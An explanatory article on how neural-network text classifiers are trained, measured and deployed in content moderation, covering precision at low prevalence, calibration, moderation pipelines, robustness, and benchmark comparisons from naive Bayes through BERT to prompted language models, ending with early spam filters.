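# Neural-network text classifiers and their use in automated content moderation

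## Text classifiers and the moderation systems built on them

A text classifier is a program that takes text and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", or a score for each possible label. Email providers use classifiers to keep junk out of the inbox. Social networks, forums and news sites use them for content moderation, which means finding posts that break a site's rules and deciding what to do about them. Older classifiers, such as naive Bayes filters, count words. Newer ones are neural networks, mainly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from data.

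### From text to score to decision

Most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and the platform acts when that number is above a threshold it has chosen. Google's developer tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Google advises against using 0.5 as a default when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is rare. Both are usually true in moderation.

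Researchers often use round numbers as classifier thresholds. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists the usual thresholds for several public classifiers of toxic or hateful comments: 0.6 for Detoxify, an open-source model, and 0.5 for two others. For a fairer comparison, the paper also adjusts each threshold until the classifier flags the same share of comments as the reference labels do.

A classifier learns to produce these scores from labelled examples. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes the process for an abuse classifier. The platform collects a sample of posts, reviewers mark each one "abusive" or "not abusive", and the model learns to approximate their decisions. To train a neural classifier, a program repeatedly computes a score for a training post, compares it with the reviewer's label, and adjusts the network's weights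 slightly to bring the next score closer to the label. The penalty for error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. If a post is spam, a spam score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, so confident mistakes lead to the largest adjustments. Because a large network can memorise its training set, developers test it on labelled posts that they kept out of training.

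Many of the problems with text classifiers start with the labels people supply for training. The first version of Detoxify was trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. *Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms* (Arora, Nakov and colleagues, 2021) describes that dataset as having almost 160,000 comments in six classes, including "threat", "insult" and "identity hate". The same survey compared the published rules of 42 platforms and found that what they cover varies a lot. A classifier trained on one site's labels will therefore make some errors in applying another site's rules, however well it learned those labels.

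Reviewers who apply the same rule also disagree. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label posts containing slurs that some people in those communities use among themselves. The three groups scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The exact figures mean little because the study had only 21 completed sets of labels, from volunteers recruited through AI research networks. Still, the results give reason to doubt that asking someone from the right community yields a single right answer. In all the measures below, "correct" means "matches the labels".

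### Measuring the errors

Comparing a classifier's decisions with the labels sorts posts into four groups: true positives (TP, violations flagged), false positives (FP, permitted posts flagged), false negatives (FN, violations missed) and true negatives (TN, permitted posts left alone). Google defines the standard measures from these counts. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, TP / (TP + FP). Precision is calculated from both violations and permitted posts, so it depends on prevalence, which is how common violations are.

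Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, 10,000, break a rule. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9,000 of the violations and 9,900 of the 990,000 permitted posts. Its precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of the posts it flags are permitted. The table also shows what happens when violations are ten times rarer and when the site sets a stricter threshold.

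| Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Violations flagged | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | about 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 1% | 70% | 0.1% | 7,000 | 990 | about 88% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | about 41% |

The classifier is the same in the first two rows. With prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f, precision equals pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.1% with the same 90% recall, a site needs a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one wrong flag in every 10,000 permitted posts. The stricter threshold in the third row raises precision but misses 3,000 violations, compared with 1,000 at the looser threshold.

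Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't show any of this. It is 98.9% in the first row, but a program that never flags anything would score 99%. Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. It is 0.62 in the first row and 0.78 in the third. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though a platform may consider one more important than the other.

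Real prevalence tends to be near the low end of the table, where precision is worst. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the 90%-recall classifier above would have a precision of about 21%. None of the classifiers the team tested had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Many of the false positives were tweets that were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5%.

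Platforms use some of these terms for different quantities. In *Prevalence*, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines the term as the estimated share of content views that were views of violating content. Each view of a violating post counts, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing to the figure. Meta can therefore lower it without catching more violations, by removing violating posts sooner or showing them to fewer people. Because the figure is not a share of posts, it cannot be used in the formula above. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* calculates "enforcement precision" from removals rather than from everything a classifier flags.

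A third figure, the proactive rate, is the share of the content a platform acted on that its own systems found before any user reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) put the rate for hate speech at over 97%, up from 23.6% when reporting began, and acknowledged that the number leaves out whatever the company missed. The proactive rate resembles recall, but it can be high when recall is low. If a platform removes 100 of 10,000 violating posts and its systems found 97 of those 100 before users reported them, its proactive rate is 97% and its recall is about 1%.

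Outsiders can seldom measure recall, because they need the platform's decisions and a random sample of everything else. The social network Bluesky is an exception because it publishes a log of its moderation labels. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones by hand. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but in the random sample they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled, a recall of 0.222. The recall figure is less certain because a random sample of 1,000 contains few harmful posts. Most of the service's labels concern sexual content, largely images, so neither figure measures the performance of a text classifier alone.

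### Whether a score means what it appears to mean

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence scores, before any thresholding, match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its predictions that were right, giving fuller bins more weight. A model that is 95% confident in every prediction and right 80% of the time has an error of 15%.

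Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, while smaller, older ones had not been. They explained that once a network gets nearly every training example right, training keeps pushing its scores closer to 0 and 1 because this still reduces the logarithmic penalty. They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data. Large networks are not always overconfident, however. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers of their time were among the best calibrated. Moderation models were still poorly calibrated in 2024, when Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine language models built to screen what users type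 into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. The lowest average calibration error among the nine was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' answers.

Calibration and sorting ability are separate properties of a classifier. A program that gives every post a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated on the site in the first row of the table, but useless because it can't sort them. Tonneau and colleagues found roughly the reverse in classifiers that were too imprecise to use on their own but still put half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores.

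What a score means also depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a developer trains a model on a set in which half the posts are abusive, and the model is well calibrated there. A score of 0.8 then means odds of four to one that a post is abusive. If the developer uses the model on a site where 1% of posts are abusive and nothing else differs, those odds fall by a factor of 99, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 4%.

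Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer, outputs a probability that predicts how readers will react to a comment. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts on Social Media* (2025) interprets a toxicity score of 0.7 as seven in ten people finding the comment toxic. A mildly rude remark that everyone recognises as rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

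### The moderation pipeline

A platform rarely runs a classifier by itself. A typical system has six stages.

1. Cheap fixed rules come first. Blocklists stop particular words, links, accounts or internet addresses. Hash matching stops known files: the system computes a short string, the hash, from each upload and looks it up in a database. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish cryptographic hashes, which change completely if one pixel changes, from perceptual hashes, which change only a little and so catch near-copies. After the Christchurch mosque shooting in 2019, Facebook loaded hashes of about 800 versions of the attacker's video. In the first day it blocked some 1.2 million of at least 1.5 million attempts to upload it.

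2. A classifier scores posts that match nothing on file.

3. The score decides where the post goes. A common design has two thresholds: the system acts automatically above the upper one, leaves the post alone below the lower one, and sends everything between them to a human queue. Action need not mean removal, and on Bluesky many labels only put a warning in front of the post.

4. The platform notifies the author of the decision.

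5. The author may appeal, and someone looks again.

6. The decisions of reviewers go back into the training data for the next version of the classifier.

Choices made at the third stage affect how much platforms spend. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows how to set the two thresholds when the budget for human review is fixed. To minimize errors, reviewers should take the posts with scores nearest 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. If the goal is the best F1 instead, the ideal cut-off for a calibrated classifier is half the highest F1 it can achieve, or 0.3 for a classifier that can reach 0.6, and the range of scores worth reviewing also shifts.

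Platforms usually order the queue by harm instead. Meta reviews the potentially most harmful content first because it found that its reviewers were spending too much time on minor or plainly innocent posts. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a queue for Twitter, ranking tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, review prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. For English, they estimate that preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue. They conclude that Twitter lacked reviewers more than technology. The simulation relies on an assumed wage and assumed reviewing speeds, but these assumptions tend to overstate the cost.

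Accounts differ on how much people still decide. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person, and people measure quality instead. In Bluesky's log, the median label for pornography arrived in 7.1 seconds, which fits that description, but the median for rudeness was 8.4 days, which fits it poorly. Singh and colleagues interpret the long delays as a sign of human review, which is plausible, though a delay is only indirect evidence.

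Successful appeals can show the minimum share of a platform's removals that were wrong. If a platform removes 10,000 posts and reverses 300 of those removals on appeal, then at least 3% were wrong by its own standards. The true share could be far higher, because most people never appeal and those who do are not typical. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* therefore describes appeals as a good bound on error but a poor estimate of it. Reversed removals also don't measure how many violations stayed up.

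The sixth stage has a similar blind spot. Reviewers mostly label posts that the classifier or a user has already flagged, so a kind of abuse that nobody flags produces no labels, and the next model is no better at finding it. To find out what it is missing, a platform also has to pay people to label random posts, most of which are harmless.

### Spam, harassment and copyright

All three problems pass through this machinery, and they strain it in different places.

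Spammers work for profit and have the budget to test a filter constantly, sending a thousand variants of a message and keeping whichever one gets through. But bulk sending leaves traces outside the text, such as the sender's address and the links in the message, and a filter can use those even when the wording is new. Filters use strict thresholds for marking a message as spam because missed spam is mostly a nuisance, except when it is fraud, while a job offer sent to the junk folder can do real damage.

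A comment's text is often not enough to determine whether it is harassment. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) describes a crude sexual insult used as a greeting, which may be a joke between close friends but is harmful when several people post it on a stranger's page. Meta banned that kind of word regardless of intent, but it relies on user reports for much of the rest. The bullying prevalence figure in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* excludes cases that require a deeper understanding of context. The classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* receive a comment's text but not the comment it replies to. The speaker's identity can also matter as much as the words. For two of the three slurs that Chance and colleagues studied, Perspective's scores agreed better with annotators when they imagined the author as an outsider than when they imagined the author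 as a member of their own group. False negatives leave people exposed to abuse, and false positives may well silence members of the group that the rule exists to protect.

Copyright enforcement starts from a known work, so platforms rely mainly on matching and make little use of classification. People evade matching by altering the copy, and TSPA mentions added borders, random noise and slight changes of pitch. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the use is lawful, because that depends on licences and on exceptions for parody, teaching or news reporting, and the file doesn't contain that information. Rightsholders sue platforms that miss copies, as the media company Viacom sued YouTube, whereas a user who loses a lawful upload may need months and legal help to get it back, according to an account cited by Gorwa and colleagues. They argue that this pressure favours removal over careful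 checking.

Tonneau and colleagues found that, five months after posting, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than otherwise similar neutral tweets. They detected no such difference for hateful tweets. Scams may be easier to recognise, or Twitter may have given them higher priority.

### Robustness

Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on texts that differ from its training data. These differences can arise in two ways, which require different remedies.

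An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered to change the classifier's output without changing how people read it. The attack has worked if the original scores above the threshold, the altered version scores below it, and a careful reviewer would give both the same label. Users who work out which words are on a blocklist and misspell them are making adversarial examples by hand. Attacks can also get harmless content flagged. TSPA warns that people can craft a harmless file whose perceptual hash matches that of a banned one, then trick others into posting it so that they are penalized.

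The other is distribution shift, where the texts in use differ from the training texts, even if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Slang changes, a war breaks out, or a company buys a model trained on Wikipedia and runs it on a gaming forum. A change in prevalence is also a shift, so the fall from 48% to 8% in the table happens without any attacker. Tonneau and colleagues saw something similar when they moved from curated benchmarks to a representative day of tweets. The classifiers did worse on the tweets, where merely offensive posts were far more common than in the test sets.

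A platform can measure shift by labelling a fresh random sample of posts, and can often restore accuracy by retraining on that sample. Random samples are much less useful against deliberate alteration, because the risk depends on the best trick a motivated person can find, and the average post contains no tricks. A filter can have 95% recall on last week's mail and still miss every message from one sender who has found a gap, and that sender will look for another gap once the developers close the first.

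Attacks and distribution shift overlap in practice, since texts altered to fool a classifier are unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues tested moderation models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety rules. One model, WildGuard, still classified them well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. A platform that checked only the F1 would have missed that the scores it used to decide which posts could skip human review had become unreliable. In the same paper, the F1 of another model, Llama-Guard, ranged from 44.4% to 74.6% depending on which chatbot had written the answers it was judging, even with no attack aimed at the classifier's weak spots.

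## How neural networks overtook word counts on public benchmarks

For decades most text classifiers used a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs in a text, regardless of order. On some tasks, modern neural networks barely improve on this method.

### Naive Bayes and other word-count classifiers

Naive Bayes picks the class c for which the product P(c) × P(w₁|c) × P(w₂|c) × … is largest. P(c) is the share of training texts that belong to the class, and P(w|c) is the share of the class's words that are the word w. Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if words occur independently of each other within a class. They don't, which is why the method is called naive. A word that never occurred in a class would make the whole product zero, so developers usually add 1 to every count:

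P(w|c) = (count of w in c + 1) / (number of words in c + size of the vocabulary)

In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) classify the text "predictable with no fun" using five short film reviews as training data. Three are negative ("just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy", "no surprises and very few laughs") and two are positive ("very powerful", "the most fun film of the summer"). The negative reviews contain 14 words and the positive ones 9, with 20 distinct words in total. The program drops "with" because it is not in the training set. The negative class then scores 3/5 × 2/34 × 2/34 × 1/34, or about 0.000061, and the positive class scores 2/5 × 1/29 × 1/29 × 2/29, or about 0.000033. Naive Bayes therefore labels the text negative, with a probability of about 65%.

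Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each word has a fixed weight, log [P(w|negative) / P(w|positive)]. The classifier labels a text "negative" if the total is above zero.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting odds, 3 to 2 | +0.41 |
| "predictable" | +0.53 |
| "no" | +0.53 |
| "fun" | −0.85 |
| Total | +0.62 |

The answer is right, but the program counted "fun" as praise even though "no" comes right before it. "No fun" by itself would score only +0.09, and with even starting odds the program would have labelled it positive.

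Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs) also add up one weight per word, but they set the weights differently. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the training labels, so two words that always appear together don't count double. An SVM treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per word and looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Developers often replace the raw counts in these models with TF-IDF values, which give less weight to words that appear in most texts.

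None of these methods can distinguish "The film was good, not bad at all" from "The film was bad, not good at all", because the two sentences contain the same words and a bag-of-words classifier must give them the same score. A developer can work around this by counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words, or by adding a prefix to every word that follows a negation, so that "not good" becomes "not NOT_good".

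In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tried adding word pairs and a negation prefix to classifiers of 1,400 film reviews, half of them positive. Their best result was 82.9%, from an SVM that recorded only whether each word was present. Adding word pairs gave 82.7%, and the negation prefix made almost no difference. The same kinds of classifier had reached 90% and above on some topics in earlier work. Pang and colleagues noticed that reviewers often build up an expectation and then reverse it, for example by praising the plot and the cast before writing that the film fails. Most of the words in such a review suggest the opposite of its verdict, and adding a prefix to the word after "not" can't correct for that.

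### Embeddings, convolutional networks and recurrent networks

A bag of words also treats every word as unrelated to every other. If "dreadful" is missing from the training reviews, a word-count classifier learns nothing about it from "awful". Word embeddings give each word a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a program learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers, so what a classifier learns about "awful" carries over to "dreadful". The simplest way to use embeddings is to average those of all the words in a text and feed the average to a linear classifier, as the fastText library does, but averaging still discards word order.

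A convolutional network keeps some information about word order. It slides a set of small filters along the text, each covering perhaps three words at a time. A filter multiplies the embeddings in its window by learned weights to produce one number per window, and the network usually keeps the largest number from each filter. Training can produce a filter that gives a high value for "not good" wherever the phrase appears, but a filter three words wide can't connect a "however" to praise forty words earlier.

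Recurrent networks can in principle make that connection. They process the text one word at a time and keep a running list of numbers, the state. At each step the new state depends on the current word's embedding x and the previous state h, in the basic version as

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where training sets W, U and b. The classifier reads its label off the final state. In practice the influence of early words fades over a long text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with extra learned terms, called gates, that control how much of the old state survives each step.

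### Pretrained transformers

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that processes all the words of a text at once. A tokenizer first cuts the text into words and word pieces. Each piece gets an embedding, and BERT adds a second embedding for its position, so the two film sentences above now give the network different inputs. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant every other piece is to a given piece, and uses these weights to mix information from the whole text into that piece's numbers. After several layers, the numbers for "good" in "not good" differ from those for "good" elsewhere.

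Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a program hides a word and trains the network to guess it from the words on both sides. Google did this with about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. To guess the missing word in "The film was so ___ that I walked out", a network needs some representation of what makes people walk out of films, which later helps it classify reviews.

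The second stage is fine-tuning. A developer replaces the word-guessing part of the network with a small new layer that outputs a score for each label, then trains the whole network on labelled examples, changing the pretrained weights only slightly. In *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, Galke and Scherp (2021) fine-tuned BERT, which has 110 million weights, on about 11,000 newsgroup posts. Training and testing together took 15 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Text length is limited in practice because the work of comparing every piece with every other grows with the square of the length. Galke and Scherp cut all inputs off at 512 pieces. ModernBERT, a later redesign, accepts 8,192.

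### How much accuracy improved

The broadest comparison of these methods is *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* by Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022). Its current version covers methods published up to May 2026. They collected published scores and filled the gaps with their own experiments, running each neural model five times from different random starting points. Scores are only comparable if everyone trains and tests on the same texts, so they checked the split between training and test texts for every result they used. They left out papers that had changed the split, dropped classes, trained on fewer examples or added outside data.

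Five of their datasets give each text a single label. 20 Newsgroups has 18,846 forum posts from 20 discussion groups. R8 and R52 are Reuters news stories from 1987, sorted into 8 and 52 topics. Ohsumed contains medical abstracts sorted by disease. The movie review set has 10,662 single sentences, each labelled positive or negative. The table shows the percentage of test texts that each method labelled correctly. The wide network is an ordinary neural network that receives only word counts. For the row without positions, Galke and Scherp switched off BERT's position embeddings.

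| Method | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on single words | 83.44 | 97.49 | 94.70 | 67.40 | 76.36 |
| Wide network on word counts | 83.31 | 97.27 | 93.89 | 63.95 | 76.72 |
| Convolutional network | 82.15 | 95.71 | 87.59 | 58.44 | 77.75 |
| LSTM | 75.43 | 96.09 | 90.48 | 51.10 | 77.33 |
| BERT-base without positions | 81.47 | 97.39 | 94.70 | 65.18 | 80.35 |
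| BERT-base | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| DeBERTa-base, a later encoder | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |

The clear improvement over word counts came with pretrained transformers, not with neural networks in general. The wide network does about as well as the SVM or worse. The convolutional network and the LSTM lose to the SVM on all four topic datasets, by wide margins on Ohsumed, and beat it only on movie reviews, where other convolutional networks reached about 81%.

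How much BERT improves on word counts depends on the task. On R8, it gets about 12 more of the 2,189 test stories right than the SVM, and on movie reviews it gets about 364 more right out of 3,554. A story about crude oil almost always contains words that stories on other topics rarely use, so counting words is enough to identify its topic. Praise and complaint share much of their vocabulary and differ mainly in how the words combine. The gap is also wide on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, where BERT reached an F1 of 54.18 and the best word-count network 40.07. On a set of Reuters topics, the two scored 92.21 and 88.15.

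Word order is only part of the explanation, however. Without positions, BERT is no better than the SVM on any of the topic datasets, but it is still 4 points better on movie reviews. Those 4 points probably come from pretraining. The movie-review training set has only about 7,100 sentences of about 25 words. Many useful words therefore rarely appear in it, but pretraining has already taught BERT to represent them similarly to words that appear more often. Removing positions also lowers BERT's score by about 6 points on 20 Newsgroups and Ohsumed, as much as on movie reviews, which is evidence against the idea that order matters only for sentiment. But the experiment is rough, because BERT was pretrained with positions and removing them afterwards may hurt its performance in other ways.

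Word-count models still occasionally score higher. On a collection of economics papers with 5,661 possible labels, the word-count network scored 45.38 and BERT-base 42.08. Scherp and colleagues suggest that a model trained from scratch may fit such an unevenly distributed set of labels more easily.

### One model, many published scores

The review also includes a warning about all such tables, because published scores for the same BERT model on the same dataset differ by up to 13 points. On Ohsumed, one paper reported 60.46 for BERT-base, while Scherp and colleagues got 73.54. They suspect that the paper used a poor learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, but the paper does not report it. In their own runs, lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised the Ohsumed score by 2 points. Differences in text preparation, batch size and random starting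 points can add to the spread.

This matters because researchers judge new methods by comparing them with BERT. The paper with the score of 60.46 also reported 76.13 for BERT on movie reviews, slightly below the plain SVM in the table. Anyone who read only that paper would conclude that BERT was no improvement on older methods and that the paper's new method was a large advance. Scherp and colleagues found that many newer methods score no better than simple baselines. TextGCN, a well-known network that turns the texts into a graph of words and documents, scores below logistic regression on four of the five datasets.

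The large gap on movie reviews remains despite this problem, because every other BERT score they list for that dataset is between 85.7 and 86.9. On R8, where the gap is small, published BERT scores range from 96.78 to 98.2, so whether BERT beats the SVM's 97.49 depends on which score is used.

### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted language models

Large language models can classify text without fine-tuning. The user describes the labels in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model writes its answer. Scherp and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned encoders (BERT and its relatives) usually do better when enough labelled examples exist. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 16 examples per class in the prompt, scored 91.58 on R8, almost 6 points below the SVM.

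However, with the same simple prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 89.15 on movie reviews, ahead of BERT-base. A more elaborate method reached 92.39, the best movie review score in the comparison. It asked the model to list clues before answering, used another encoder to help choose the examples, and took a vote over several runs. Some of these results may be too high, since the test texts have been online for years and could be in the language models' training data.

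The age of the models is a bigger problem. The review's single-label comparison covers the language models GPT-3.5, Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3, released between 2022 and 2024. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) tested two newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, against three fine-tuned encoders. The table gives the best F1 for each type of model and the range of running costs at January 2026 prices.

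| Dataset | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Encoder cost per million texts | Prompted cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 94.63 | 91.35 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 99.40 | 98.83 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short phrases) | 94.42 | 94.41 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| IMDB (sentiment of full reviews) | 94.84 | 96.48 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |

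The encoders win on topics, tie on short phrases and lose on long reviews. One likely reason for their lead on AG News is that its labels depend on convention, such as whether a story about a software company's profits counts as "business" or "technology". An encoder learns that convention from 120,000 labelled examples, while a prompted model has to guess it. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division on six difficult datasets. Fine-tuned encoders often did better, especially where the labels followed patterns in the text, while language models did better on tasks that needed deeper understanding or knowledge of the world. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer current models, so the accuracy gap may have since closed or reversed.

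The number of labelled examples a small specialised model needs to match a large general one varies. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) puts it at about 100 on average over eight tasks. Tasks with only two classes needed considerably more, and allowing for the variation between training runs raised the number by another 100 to 200%. Labelling that many examples is still a modest amount of work for a site with paid reviewers. But a platform that has just written a new rule has no labelled examples for it, so a model that can follow a written description has a clear advantage. Tests of language models on actual moderation data are covered later, with policy-reading systems.

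Recent projects still choose encoders for routine sorting. *WildSEEK* (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT to label the kinds of questions people ask chatbots, after prompting without examples gave unsatisfactory results. The fine-tuned model labelled 1,000 questions in 11 seconds. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart sorted survey answers into 16 classes. A fine-tuned encoder got an F1 of 96%, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. Combining the two gave 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 alone.

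### Reasons for adoption besides accuracy

If accuracy on topics were the only consideration, many companies could have kept their SVMs. Neural classifiers had other attractions.

Neural networks need less work by hand than word counts. Pang and colleagues tried negation prefixes, word pairs, parts of speech, adjectives alone and the position of each word in the review, but none consistently improved on plain word presence. Two graduate students who listed telling words from intuition got 58% and 64%, partly because people don't think to list useful clues such as "still" or a question mark. The way words are counted can also depend on the task. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) used the logarithm of each word's frequency in its word-count baselines for topics, but only each word's presence or absence for sentiment. With a pretrained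 encoder, a developer mostly chooses a learning rate and a number of passes through the data. Those choices can also go wrong, as the 13-point spread shows, but the developer doesn't have to design new features for each task.

Neural classifiers can also apply what they learn in one language to another. A word-count filter trained on English has no weight for a Hindi word. A multilingual encoder such as XLM-R, pretrained on about 300 billion tokens in 100 languages, represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways across languages. A company can therefore fine-tune it on labeled English posts and run it on Hindi posts, usually with some loss of accuracy. RETVec, which encodes text for Gmail's spam filter, was also built for many languages. Benchmark evidence for other languages is limited because all the datasets in the review are in English. Scherp and colleagues expect word counts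 to do even better in languages with many word endings, where word order matters less. The opposite is equally plausible, since each word in such languages has many forms and the classifier sees each form less often.

Pretraining also uses unlabelled text, which platforms have in enormous amounts, whereas labelling takes reviewers' time. An SVM learns only from labelled examples, but a company can continue training BERT to guess missing words in its own users' posts, including their slang, before anyone labels them.

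Finally, encoders became cheap enough to run on every comment. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has 40% fewer weights, runs 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tasks. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured for short phrases, scoring a billion comments would cost about $5,200 with DistilBERT running without a graphics card, and about $192,000 with the cheapest prompted language model. Word-count classifiers are even cheaper. An encoder also gives a probability for each label, which a platform needs to set thresholds and check calibration, whereas many commercial language models return only the label or a score whose meaning changes between versions.

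### No moderation data and no opponents

None of the benchmarks in these comparisons is a moderation dataset. They contain newswire stories, medical abstracts, encyclopedia entries, film reviews and, in GoEmotions, Reddit comments. The Reddit comments are the most similar to what moderators review, but they are labeled for emotions rather than rule violations. The classes are also far more balanced than on a real platform. Half of the film reviews are negative, whereas few posts on a platform violate its rules, so high accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't imply usable precision in moderation.

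The benchmarks also contain no texts by people trying to evade a filter, whether by misspelling words or by rewriting a text after it was blocked. The Reuters journalists of 1987 wanted readers to know what their stories were about, and film critics wanted readers to know whether they liked the film. The scores therefore don't measure how well any of these methods would cope with deliberate evasion.

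## Spam: the Gmail filter

Spammers were trying to evade filters long before the filters used neural networks. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounts that early products blocked messages containing words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe", and that spammers responded with "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Twenty years later, Google rebuilt part of Gmail's filter around a small neural network that gives a word and its misspelt versions similar embeddings.

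### Statistical filters and how spammers got round them

Statistical filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), described one he had written for his own mail. Researchers had presented two such filters in 1998, but the better one caught only 92% of spam and flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail, as Graham later noted in *Better Bayesian Filtering*.

Graham had first spent six months writing rules by hand. Searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam with 1.2% false positives, but the last few percent were hard to catch without flagging more legitimate mail. So he took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and had a program count every word, including those in the headers and formatting code. Each word got a spam probability

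p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G),

where b and g are the word's counts in spam and in legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages. The factor of 2 makes false positives less likely. Graham kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message, the program picked the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them in a variant of naive Bayes:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

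The filter classified a message as spam if P was above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages. One of the strongest signs of spam was "ff0000", the code for bright red text.

Graham expected misspellings to backfire, since a disguised word almost never occurs in honest mail and so becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original. This happens only after the new spelling has appeared about five times. Until then, the filter assigns the word a default spam probability of 0.4, which is so close to neutral that the word will rarely be among the fifteen used to score a message. A spammer who keeps inventing spellings can therefore usually prevent the disguised words from affecting the score.

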